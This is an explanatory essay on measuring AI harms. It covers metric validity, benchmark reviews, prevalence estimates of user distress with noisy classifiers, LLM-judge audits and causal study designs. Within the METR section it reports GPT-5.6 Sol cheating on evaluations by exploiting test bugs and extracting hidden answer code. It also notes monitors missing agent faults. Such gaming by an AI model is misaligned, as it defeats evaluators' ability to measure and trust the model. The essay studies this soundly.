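Social scientists have several ways to test a measure of something nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) sets out seven of them for people who build computer systems, and Wallach and colleagues recommend the same seven for generative AI. An analyst could apply all seven to the need rate.

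*Face validity* means that the metric and its results look plausible. Jacobs and Wallach call this check a "sniff test". If a colleague read twenty of the flagged conversations and found that twelve contained sentences like "I need you to fix this spreadsheet", the metric would fail, and the analyst would have to rewrite the classifier's instructions. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains that failing this check is enough to reject a measure, but passing it doesn't establish that the measure is valid.

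To check *content validity*, the analyst compares the metric with her definition of dependence. If the definition includes lost sleep, neglected friends and failed attempts to stop, the need rate leaves out nearly all of it. The need rate also includes people it shouldn't, such as a blind user who needs the chatbot to read his mail. And because it counts conversations rather than people, a man who says he needs the chatbot in a new conversation every night is counted thirty times a month, while a woman who says so once in a month-long conversation is counted once.

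*Convergent validity* requires the metric to agree with another validated measure of the same or a similar concept. The company could ask 1,000 consenting users to complete a questionnaire on relational dependency and compare their answers with how often they say they need the chatbot. A correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, would be encouraging. If the two measures disagreed, the analyst couldn't immediately tell whether the classifier was faulty or the questionnaire defined dependence differently.

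The same 0.5 looks much worse if the need rate has a correlation of 0.7 with the number of messages people send. Talkative users have more chances to say they need the chatbot, so the metric may mostly measure talkativeness. This is a failure of *discriminant validity*, which requires a measure to differ from measures of other concepts. Some correlation is expected because dependent people probably do write more, so a correlation of zero would also be suspicious.

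A metric has *predictive validity* if it predicts something outside itself that should go with the concept. For example, people who have said they need the chatbot should be more likely than others to keep trying to reconnect during an hour-long outage. Plausible proxies can fail this test. Google DeepMind found that the frequency of manipulative cues didn't predict how far people changed their minds.

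To test *hypothesis validity*, the analyst checks whether the metric reproduces a result researchers already have good reason to believe. In the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, people felt more distress at parting from the warmer ones, so the need rate should be higher for a warm version of the product than for a cold one. If it isn't, the definition or the classifier may be wrong. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a different instrument based on the same definition. If the expected difference then appears, the problem is probably the classifier.

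*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Executives who want a lower need rate may approve a model that answers "I need you" with a lecture about making friends, and a lonely user may then stop confiding in anyone. Staff might also treat a disabled person's practical need as a symptom. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1987 that a measure's consequences are fundamental to its validity, though some people would call such harms a problem of policy, not measurement. An analyst who can foresee that a number will lead to bad decisions should at least say so.

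No set of results makes a metric valid for every purpose. Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, although high-stakes decisions require more. The analyst must also repeat the checks before using the metric in a new setting. A need rate that works well for a companion app may be useless in a medical app, where patients say they need the chatbot because it reminds them to take their pills.

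### How many benchmarks pass?

Few developers of language-model benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, report checks this thorough. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language technology conferences. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded how the developers defined what they wanted to measure, chose tasks, scored answers and supported their claims.

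| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues set no overall pass mark, so they don't count how many benchmarks passed, but they report that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Even the better figures are less impressive than they look, because 47.8% of the definitions that papers gave were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness", and a paper could count towards the 53.4% even if its evidence wasn't very good.

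The review has limitations. Two experts who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a chance-corrected scale. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review. These may be better or worse than the benchmarks it covered, and they matter a lot to anyone who reads system cards.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should generally do well on the other.

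Many pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label, whether bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content, had correlations that were near zero or negative. Among capability benchmarks, reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with each other, so the two kinds of test may not be measuring separate abilities.

BBQ, a widely used test of bias, behaved more like a test of reasoning when Desai and colleagues scored it by accuracy. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so it can improve its score just by getting better at reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model,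 so an executive could easily assume that a model is less biased when it only reasons better.

Scoring methods also affected the results. In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, benchmarks that used an LLM judge tended to rank models similarly. Both using an LLM judge predicted similar rankings better than testing the same concept did. Two safety tests might therefore agree mainly because they use the same kind of grader.

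These results don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues note that some good measures combine signs that needn't occur together, such as the Apgar score, which adds up five separate observations of a newborn. "Bias" may also cover several different things. Their analysis also doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which could explain why so many capability tests agree. But a company can't replace one safety benchmark with another just because they share a name.

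### One test, three results

A scoring rule can matter even more within a single test. In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules for handling cheating attempts.

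| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate is roughly on par with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. An executive would plan quite differently for these two estimates, although both come from the same model taking the same test.

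Each rule depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the attempts as failures understates its ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes overstates its ability if it couldn't. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

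METR says none of the three numbers is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones on software and research tasks. This is a good way to handle a broken measurement. Publishing only the 11.3-hour figure would have followed METR's usual method but hidden how much the result depended on one rule.

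The need rate would require similar decisions about jokes and role-play, and the analyst should report how much the rate changes under each rule.

### Harms that resist counting

Some people object to measuring AI risks at all, arguing that numbers draw attention away from harms that are hard to count. If executives see the need rate every Monday, they will probably set a target for it, assign engineers to it and ask questions when it rises. Nobody measures whether a user slowly stops enjoying time alone, so that problem may never come up, even if it is more serious. The choice of what to count also favours some people over others. Wallach and colleagues concede that selecting particular social groups for a measure of demeaning text gives the others lower priority.

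The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more it tends to corrupt the process it was meant to monitor. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that technology companies' current business practices and the online environment make such failures worse. On this view, a better metric won't solve the problem, because executives will rely on it even more.

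Defenders of measurement reply that judgement without numbers is harder to check. If an executive says he read some conversations and they seemed fine, he may be right, but nobody can find out which conversations he read, what he was looking for or whether he would reach the same view next month. The proxy in the hospital software, for example, was badly biased, but Obermeyer and colleagues could prove this and estimate the effect of a correction because they had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health. If doctors had chosen the same patients by unrecorded hunches, the bias might have been just as bad and much harder to find.

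The reply is a persuasive reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't answer the complaint about attention. A harm that nobody counts is still easy to ignore, however carefully the company checks its other numbers. A sensible company would therefore show executives a few full case descriptions alongside the figures, and let staff raise a harm before anyone has worked out how to count it.

### Before relying on a number

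An analyst can guard against a bad proxy by using several with different weaknesses. A second questionnaire adds little if embarrassed users lie on both. The need rate and reconnection attempts during an outage are a better pair, because a user who would never admit to needing the chatbot may still try to reach it ten times in an hour. Pairs can also show when one measure improves while another gets worse. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, which a company tracking only harmful requests would miss. At least one proxy should stay out of training and staff targets, so that nobody has a reason to manipulate it.

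She should also write down what the metric leaves out. The checklist that Bean and colleagues published for benchmark designers includes stating the scope of the concept and any excluded aspects. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, argue that evaluators should define the context and the metric as explicitly as the concept. For the need rate, a few lines would do:

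- It covers English-language conversations by adults in the past month.
- It misses dependent users who never say that they need the chatbot.
- It does not measure harm to sleep, work or friendships.
- It counts conversations, so a few frequent users can raise it.

This note should appear next to the number whenever an executive sees it, since few executives will look for it in an appendix.

Finally, the analyst should decide before collecting the data what result would make her stop using the metric. Once a team has spent a year improving a number, its members will find it much easier to think of reasons why the test was unfair. She might agree with her managers to retire the need rate if its correlation with the dependency questionnaire is below 0.3 in a survey of 1,000 users, or if people who say they need the chatbot are no more likely than others to try to reconnect during an outage.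 To guard against Goodhart's law, she could also agree to retire it if it falls by a third while the questionnaire scores stay the same, though the exact cut-offs for all these tests are debatable.

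## How common is a rare harm when the detector makes mistakes?

A proxy can pass every validity test and still give a badly wrong rate. If a harm affects one or two users in a thousand, even a very accurate classifier may flag more people by mistake than correctly. The best-known rates of this kind are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

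| Signs in users' messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated the numbers of people in the last column. One person can show several kinds of sign, so the three groups overlap, and the total could be from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

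The words "possible" and "potential" are important but tend to get lost. Bentley and colleagues (2026), in a paper on testing chatbots for suicide safety, write that roughly 1.2 million weekly users "indicate a suicide plan or intent". OpenAI claimed only that these users' conversations contain explicit indicators of potential planning or intent. Nobody has checked how many of these users had a plan.

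### Users, messages and weeks

A user rate counts a person once if any of their messages qualifies, so it is usually higher than the message rate. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations of five messages in a week, and ten of them send one worrying message each. Then 1% of users, 0.1% of conversations and 0.02% of messages are counted. If one person sends all ten messages, in two conversations, the message rate is still 0.02%, but the user rate falls to 0.1% and the conversation rate to 0.02%. The user rate better indicates how many people may need help, while the message rate shows how often the model has to reply to such a message.

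OpenAI's two rates for suicide also use different definitions. The user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. We therefore can't divide one by the other to find how many such messages each person sends.

The rate also depends on the period it covers. The monthly rate is still 0.15% if the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, but nearly 0.6%, or about 4.8 million people, if they are different people each week. OpenAI published only weekly figures, so we don't know which is closer to the actual monthly rate.

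Platformer mentions that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, a rate more than 80 times OpenAI's. But the 12.6% figure covers a whole year, includes thoughts without plans, and doesn't depend on anyone having told a chatbot, so the comparison gives no reason to think that ChatGPT's users are less troubled than other people.

A classifier's mistakes also add up over messages. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, its specificity per message is 99.99%. But someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 1 in 200 chance of at least one false flag, assuming the mistakes are independent, so the specificity per user for that week is only 99.5%. In practice the mistakes probably cluster, since a horror writer may set off the classifier every night. The same number of false flags would then fall on fewer people.

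### One million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are true cases. A classifier with 80% sensitivity finds 1,200 of them and misses 300. The number of other users it flags depends on its specificity.

| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Other users flagged | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Total flagged | about 2,200 | about 6,200 |
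| Share of flagged users who are true cases | 55% | 19% |

A difference of 0.4 percentage points in specificity nearly triples the number of flagged users without finding any more cases. Overall accuracy barely reflects this increase. The less specific classifier is correct for 99.5% of users, while a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.85%.

Whether the false positives matter depends on what the company does with the flags. Showing a helpline number to five people to reach one who needs it may be well worth the annoyance. Reporting all 6,200 as true cases would overstate the problem by a factor of about four.

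OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) quantifies the problem for an LLM that labels content. If the true rate and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, and the model misses a tenth of the real cases, about half of the detections are false and the measured rate is 90% too high.

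### Correcting the rate

If the analyst knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, she can work backwards from the flagged share to the true prevalence. Every flagged user is either a true case or a mistake, so:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for LLM judges:

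prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a specificity of 99.9%, the flagged share in the example is 0.22%. The numerator is then about 0.0012 and the denominator is 0.799, which gives the correct answer of 0.15%.

But nobody knows the specificity exactly. If the analyst believes it is 99.85% when it is really 99.9%, her corrected estimate drops to 0.09%, so an error of 0.05 percentage points removes about 40% of the estimated cases. The estimate depends much less on sensitivity. If she believes the sensitivity is 60% when it is really 80%, her estimate rises only to 0.20%.

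If she assumes the specificity is 99.75%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens whenever the flagged share is lower than the assumed false positive rate. A negative prevalence is easy to recognize as an error, but an estimate of 0.09% looks reasonable even if it is wrong.

To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, she needs people to label about 15,000 users who are not cases. The sample has to be this large because mistakes are rare. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% should wrongly flag about 15 of these users, but chance alone could easily make it 8 or 23. At two minutes per user, the labeling would take 500 hours.

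OpenAI hasn't published the sensitivity or specificity behind its October estimates, or said whether it corrected them. Suppose the 0.15% for suicidal planning is the share of users the detector flagged, uncorrected for its errors, and the sensitivity is 80%. The true rate then depends heavily on the specificity, even between two values that would both look excellent. At 99.9%, the true rate is about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. At 99.99%, it is about 0.18%, or 1.4 million.

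The correction also becomes unreliable if the classifier is bad at finding cases, because low sensitivity shrinks the correction's denominator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when this denominator is small. An error of 0.05 in the specificity moves the estimate by about 0.06 when the sensitivity is 80%, but by about 0.25 when it is 20%.

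*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case. An LLM judge monitoring AI agents as they carried out transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault it was meant to find, and on one set of conversations it flagged nothing. A formula can't recover the true rate of faults from a flagged share of zero, and such a result is not evidence that faults are rare. An executive who hears "our monitor found no cases" should therefore ask how many known cases the monitor catches in a test.

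### Sampling where the cases are

The analyst could avoid the correction by having people label a random sample of users, but she would expect only about 32 true cases in a sample of 21,000. *Stratified sampling* makes better use of the labels. She sorts users into groups by the classifier's score, samples the high-scoring groups much more heavily, and weights each group by its real size.

| Classifier score | Users | Labeled | True cases found | Estimated cases in group |
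|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 95,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 380 |
| Low | 900,000 | 15,000 | 2 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 21,000 | 222 | 1,500 |

In this invented example, each labeled user stands for 5 people in the high group and 60 in the low group. Without these weights, 222 cases among 21,000 people would give a rate of 1.1%, about seven times too high.

The weighted estimate is 0.15%, with a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 85,000 labels to be as precise. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate, because its scores are used only to choose whom people review. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

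The estimate for the low group is still very uncertain. Two cases among 15,000 people could mean anything from about 15 to about 430 cases in the whole group. Sampling this group is expensive, because labelers will read thousands of ordinary conversations and find almost nothing. But the few cases in this group are the people the classifier missed, such as a user who describes a suicide plan in a language it handles badly, and an analyst who skips the group to save money can't estimate how many there are.

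### Auditing an LLM judge

A company that produces new estimates every week can't pay people to label 21,000 users each time, so an LLM judge will probably do most of the labeling. The analyst then has to audit the judge by having people label a sample without seeing its answers, and counting how many true cases it caught and how many other users it correctly left unflagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends drawing and weighting the audit sample by the same rules as the main sample, because a judge's error rates can vary across kinds of content.

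Audits of detectors often use too few examples for rare harms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked a judge that decided whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. That may be accurate enough to measure something common, but three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from under 1% to about 9%. For a harm that affects 0.15% of users, false positives would outnumber real cases at either rate.

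An audit's result also depends on how difficult its cases are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the company's coding agents. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript. It caught 97.6% of the 21 transcripts that people had rated as serious, but only 69% of the 63 rated as borderline. An audit without the borderline transcripts would have made the monitor look almost perfect. The repeated runs are a good test of the monitor's consistency, but they still leave only 21 serious cases.

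*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine a few human labels with many from a judge. The analyst starts with the rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's rate in that sample compares with its rate in the whole population:

estimate = human rate in sample + weight × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people label 20,000 randomly chosen users and find cases among 0.18% of them. The judge flags 0.26% of the same users but only 0.22% of all users, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more cases than usual. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies the 0.04-point difference by a weight and subtracts the result from 0.18%. A weight of 1 gives an estimate of 0.14%, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.16%. The analyst chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, which is near zero if the judge is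 useless.

For a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the best weight is about 0.5, and the interval is about a quarter narrower than with the human labels alone. This saving is useful, but the method still needs many human labels when cases are rare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a closely related version, which first converts each of the judge's labels into the probability that a person would call the item a case.

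With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an analyst can reuse an audit for a new model, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out. This works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models. A judge that was accurate on the old model might miss bad advice from a new one that has learned to add "please talk to someone you trust", so it seems safer to label at least some of the new model's replies.

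Whichever method she uses, her interval should account for the judge's errors as well as chance variation in the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows how to do this by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program resamples the papers, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the audit, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

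In the example with a million users, an interval that accounts only for sampling error runs from about 0.14% to 0.16%. If the analyst has audited the judge on 15,000 non-cases and 200 true cases, accounting for the judge's errors as well widens the interval to about 0.09% to 0.21%. At ChatGPT's size, the wider interval would correspond to 700,000 to 1.7 million people. OpenAI gave no intervals with its October figures.

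Even the wider interval assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the real data as in the audit. The reviewer study audited its judge on pairs that involved AI reviews and then assumed the same error rates for pairs of human reviews, which it calls plausible but untested.

### When clinicians disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people disagree about labels. OpenAI calls the 71–77% agreement among its clinicians fair, while Platformer emphasizes that they disagreed up to 29% of the time.

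Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two people would sometimes agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance.

The middle of OpenAI's range is 74% agreement. If each clinician calls half of the replies acceptable, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50, or 0.48. If each calls 80% of them acceptable, they would agree by chance 68% of the time (64% both "acceptable" plus 4% both "unacceptable"), and kappa is 0.06 / 0.32, or 0.19. The same 74% can therefore mean moderate agreement beyond chance or very little. OpenAI published neither kappa nor the split between acceptable and unacceptable replies, so readers can't tell which it was.

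A low kappa can reflect reasonable disagreement as well as carelessness. For example, a psychiatrist and a family doctor may differ on how soon to mention a crisis line. Taking the majority rating from three or more clinicians for each reply would reduce careless errors, but it wouldn't settle a real difference of opinion.

### Three measures of one improvement

OpenAI's three measures of its improvement on emotional reliance differ in both their baselines and their samples.

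| | Live traffic | Clinicians | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | About 80% fewer replies that didn't fully comply with OpenAI's guide | 42% fewer undesired answers | Compliance up from 50% to 97% |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of August 15 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of August 15 |
| Conversations | Recent real use; sample size not given | Hard conversations; 507 ratings | More than 1,000 hard conversations |

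When compliance rises from 50% to 97%, failures fall from 50% to 3%, a relative reduction of about 94%. As relative reductions, the three improvements are 80%, 42% and 94%.

The choice of baseline probably doesn't explain why the clinicians' figure is so low. GPT-4o is the older model, so the new version would probably look better against it than against the August version of GPT-5, unless the August version handled attachment worse than GPT-4o did.

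The figure is high partly because OpenAI built the test around hard conversations that its existing models didn't yet handle well, so the old model was bound to do badly. Some of its failures would also have been bad luck, and an equally good model tested on the same conversations would avoid some of those. The difference between the models in ordinary conversations must depend on how often such cases arise.

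Disagreement among the clinicians may help to explain the low figure. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, two of them would agree about 74% of the time. With that error rate, if the true share of undesired answers fell from 40% to 10%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, so a real reduction of 75% would look like one of 49%. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the clinicians' 42% and the 80% from live traffic may be closer than they seem.

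The clinicians' sample of 507 is also small. These are presumably individual replies, since OpenAI's samples for its three subjects add up to 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800" replies it says the clinicians reviewed. If half came from each model and 40% of GPT-4o's were undesired, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from roughly 24% to 56%.

For suicide and self-harm, the three measures are much closer, at 65% in live traffic, 52% by clinicians' ratings and about 61% on the automated test. The live traffic figure is probably the most useful to an executive who wants to know how much users' experience has improved, but OpenAI has published the least about how it obtained that figure.

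Tests made of hard prompts can also mislead about whether a new model misbehaves more or less than the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. Tests made of hard prompts did about as well as chance, getting 7 of 13 right.

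Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts were, on average, no more accurate than a simple guess that nothing would change, and one kind of misbehaviour turned out to be 21 times as common as forecast. The same automated graders scored both the forecasts and the real replies, so the two could match closely even if the graders were wrong. The researchers also left out temporary chats, which someone in a crisis may well prefer because they leave no record, and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data.

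### Figures since October 2025

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new prevalence figures within six months or a year. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests with simulated conversations, but gave no new rates of distress. If the October rates still held, 0.15% of 900 million users would be 1.35 million people.

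The company's later system cards instead estimate how often its models give bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts that disallowed mental health replies will fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and that its rates aren't comparable with those in the previous card. It also used a lenient statistical test that would flag up to one in ten comparisons as significant when nothing had changed, and it didn't correct for running many comparisons.

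These rates are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In October 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, but its forecast for 2026 puts bad mental health replies at no less than twice that share of turns. If both figures covered the same conversations, there would be more bad replies than messages showing these signs. The newer category is probably broader, and false positives may account for some of the difference.

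OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the updated August model broke the rules in 9.9% of its replies in simulated self-harm conversations, compared with 3.3% for the June version it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its online experiments and said it would investigate the mismatch. It didn't say how large the experiments were, and a small experiment could easily miss a real increase in a harm this rare. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* has since reported a company figure of roughly 99% compliance in such conversations, up from 86% for an earlier model.

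### Can outsiders check the numbers?

OpenAI called its October figures its best current estimates and warned that they might "change materially" as its methods and users changed. It added that small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare, and that future figures might not be comparable with these. The warnings are honest, but they make it hard to hold the company to the figures.

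Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a broader warning from Steven Adler, who led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu points out that OpenAI used its own subtitle to announce a 65–80% reduction in poor replies. Adler's response to the figures was "Prove it," according to Greenbot's *OpenAI admits 1.2 million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly*. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames intentional secrecy at the big technology companies for much of the public's ignorance about these harms.

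Adler's point about selection is fair, but the October figures are an odd example, because a company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to have disclosed that a million of its users a week may be planning suicide. The stronger criticism is that nobody else can reproduce the numbers. OpenAI could publish its classifiers' error rates, the size of its audits and an uncertainty interval for each estimate, which would answer much of that criticism without releasing any conversations.

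Outsiders can partly measure sensitivity by creating cases themselves. The nonprofit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts, held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on the teen accounts, and checked whether ChatGPT alerted the parents. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking the accounts can take hours and that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

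A dozen accounts are far too few to estimate sensitivity, and the dispute about timing makes even these results uncertain. But the method is sound, because the testers know which conversations should trigger an alert. With a few hundred accounts, all linked well in advance, they could estimate how many such conversations the system misses.

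## Did the product cause the harm?

Even with a perfectly accurate count of distressed users, an executive wouldn't know whether the chatbot had caused their distress. People who are already in trouble may seek out a chatbot because it is cheap, private and available at any hour. A chatbot may also make some people worse, for example by agreeing with their dark thoughts or taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, could account for OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning.

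The analyst's recommendation depends on the explanation. If people were already distressed when they came to the product, she should probably advise the company to improve its replies and keep the service easy to reach, because restricting it could take away someone's only confidant. If a feature of the product causes the distress, she should advise the company to change or withhold that feature, not just add a helpline number.

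Research hasn't settled whether chatbots in general cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no clear evidence that using them causes any particular mental health problem, but systematic studies are lacking. People with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily, and they may also be more likely to have their symptoms amplified, so a person's vulnerability could lead to heavier use and that use could then worsen their symptoms. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) likewise finds little research on causal effects.

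An easy first step is to check when the signs of distress appear. If a user writes about suicide in her first conversation, the chatbot is very unlikely to have caused her distress. Signs that first appear after three months are harder to interpret, because she may have been distressed all along and only then trusted the chatbot enough to mention it.

### Four ways to find a cause

An A/B test is the best protection against this confusion, since random assignment should spread already distressed users evenly between the groups. The analyst still has to assume she detects distress equally well in each group. A warmer version might lead users to confide thoughts they would have kept from a colder one, and her classifier would then find more distress even if nobody felt worse. Emailing a survey to both groups would help check this.

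An A/B test of two versions also can't show whether people would be better off with neither. To find out, researchers can run a *deactivation experiment*, in which they ask or pay randomly chosen people to stop using a product, as Zhao and colleagues did with AI assistants. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*, a plan from a research centre at New York University, describes a much larger trial for social media. After pilots with 894 people in three countries, the researchers intend to have people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants in all.

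An *encouragement experiment* is gentler. Suppose the company invites a random half of its users to turn on a reminder to take breaks. The invitation raises the share who use the reminder from 5% to 25%, and average loneliness in the invited group falls by 0.02 standard deviations. Only an extra 20% of the invited group turned the reminder on, so it reduced their loneliness by about 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1 standard deviations.

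Deactivation and encouragement experiments assume that the request affects people only by changing how they use the product. An invitation that mentions overuse might worry people who ignore it, and people who give up an app may feel better because they expected to.

Encouraging people to use a feature also works badly as a test if few respond. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports on Instagram's break reminder, which teenagers had to turn on. If an invitation raised use by only two people in a thousand, the average effect across the group would be 500 times smaller than the effect on those two, so the test would need 250,000 times as many people as one in which everybody complied. Turning the reminder on by default for a random half of teenagers would be much more informative. A former Meta data scientist told a jury that the company's core metrics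 were the reason it had rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on by default for users.

If nobody has run a randomized experiment, the analyst can look for a *natural experiment*, an event that changed the product for some people and not for others. Say a company launches a voice feature in Canada in March and in Australia in June. Between February and May, the share of users with signs of distress rises from 0.14% to 0.18% in Canada and from 0.12% to 0.13% in Australia. Subtracting Australia's rise from Canada's gives an estimated effect of 0.03 percentage points. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the launch. A wave of layoffs in Canada that spring would make the estimate wrong.

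Withdrawing a model can also serve as a natural experiment, but the results are harder to interpret. If its users become more distressed than users of other models, they may be grieving for it, as some teenagers did when Character.AI removed characters they were close to. Their grief would not show that the model had been good for them.

A matched comparison is the weakest of these designs, but it is often the only one outsiders can use. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to study people who had taken up companion chatbots such as Replika. It matched users with non-users who had similar *propensity scores*, which estimate from a person's recorded traits how likely that person was to become a user. Matching removes differences in those traits, and the study then applied difference-in-differences to the matched groups. The method assumes that the records cover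 every important difference between the groups. If a man downloads a companion app the week his marriage ends and never posts about the divorce, the comparison will wrongly attribute the misery from his divorce to the app.

### How many users does a test need?

Random assignment is little help if the test is too small. Suppose an analyst hopes that a new version will reduce the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.12%. By convention, she wants no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The latter is the test's *power*. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, she needs roughly this many people:

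users in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

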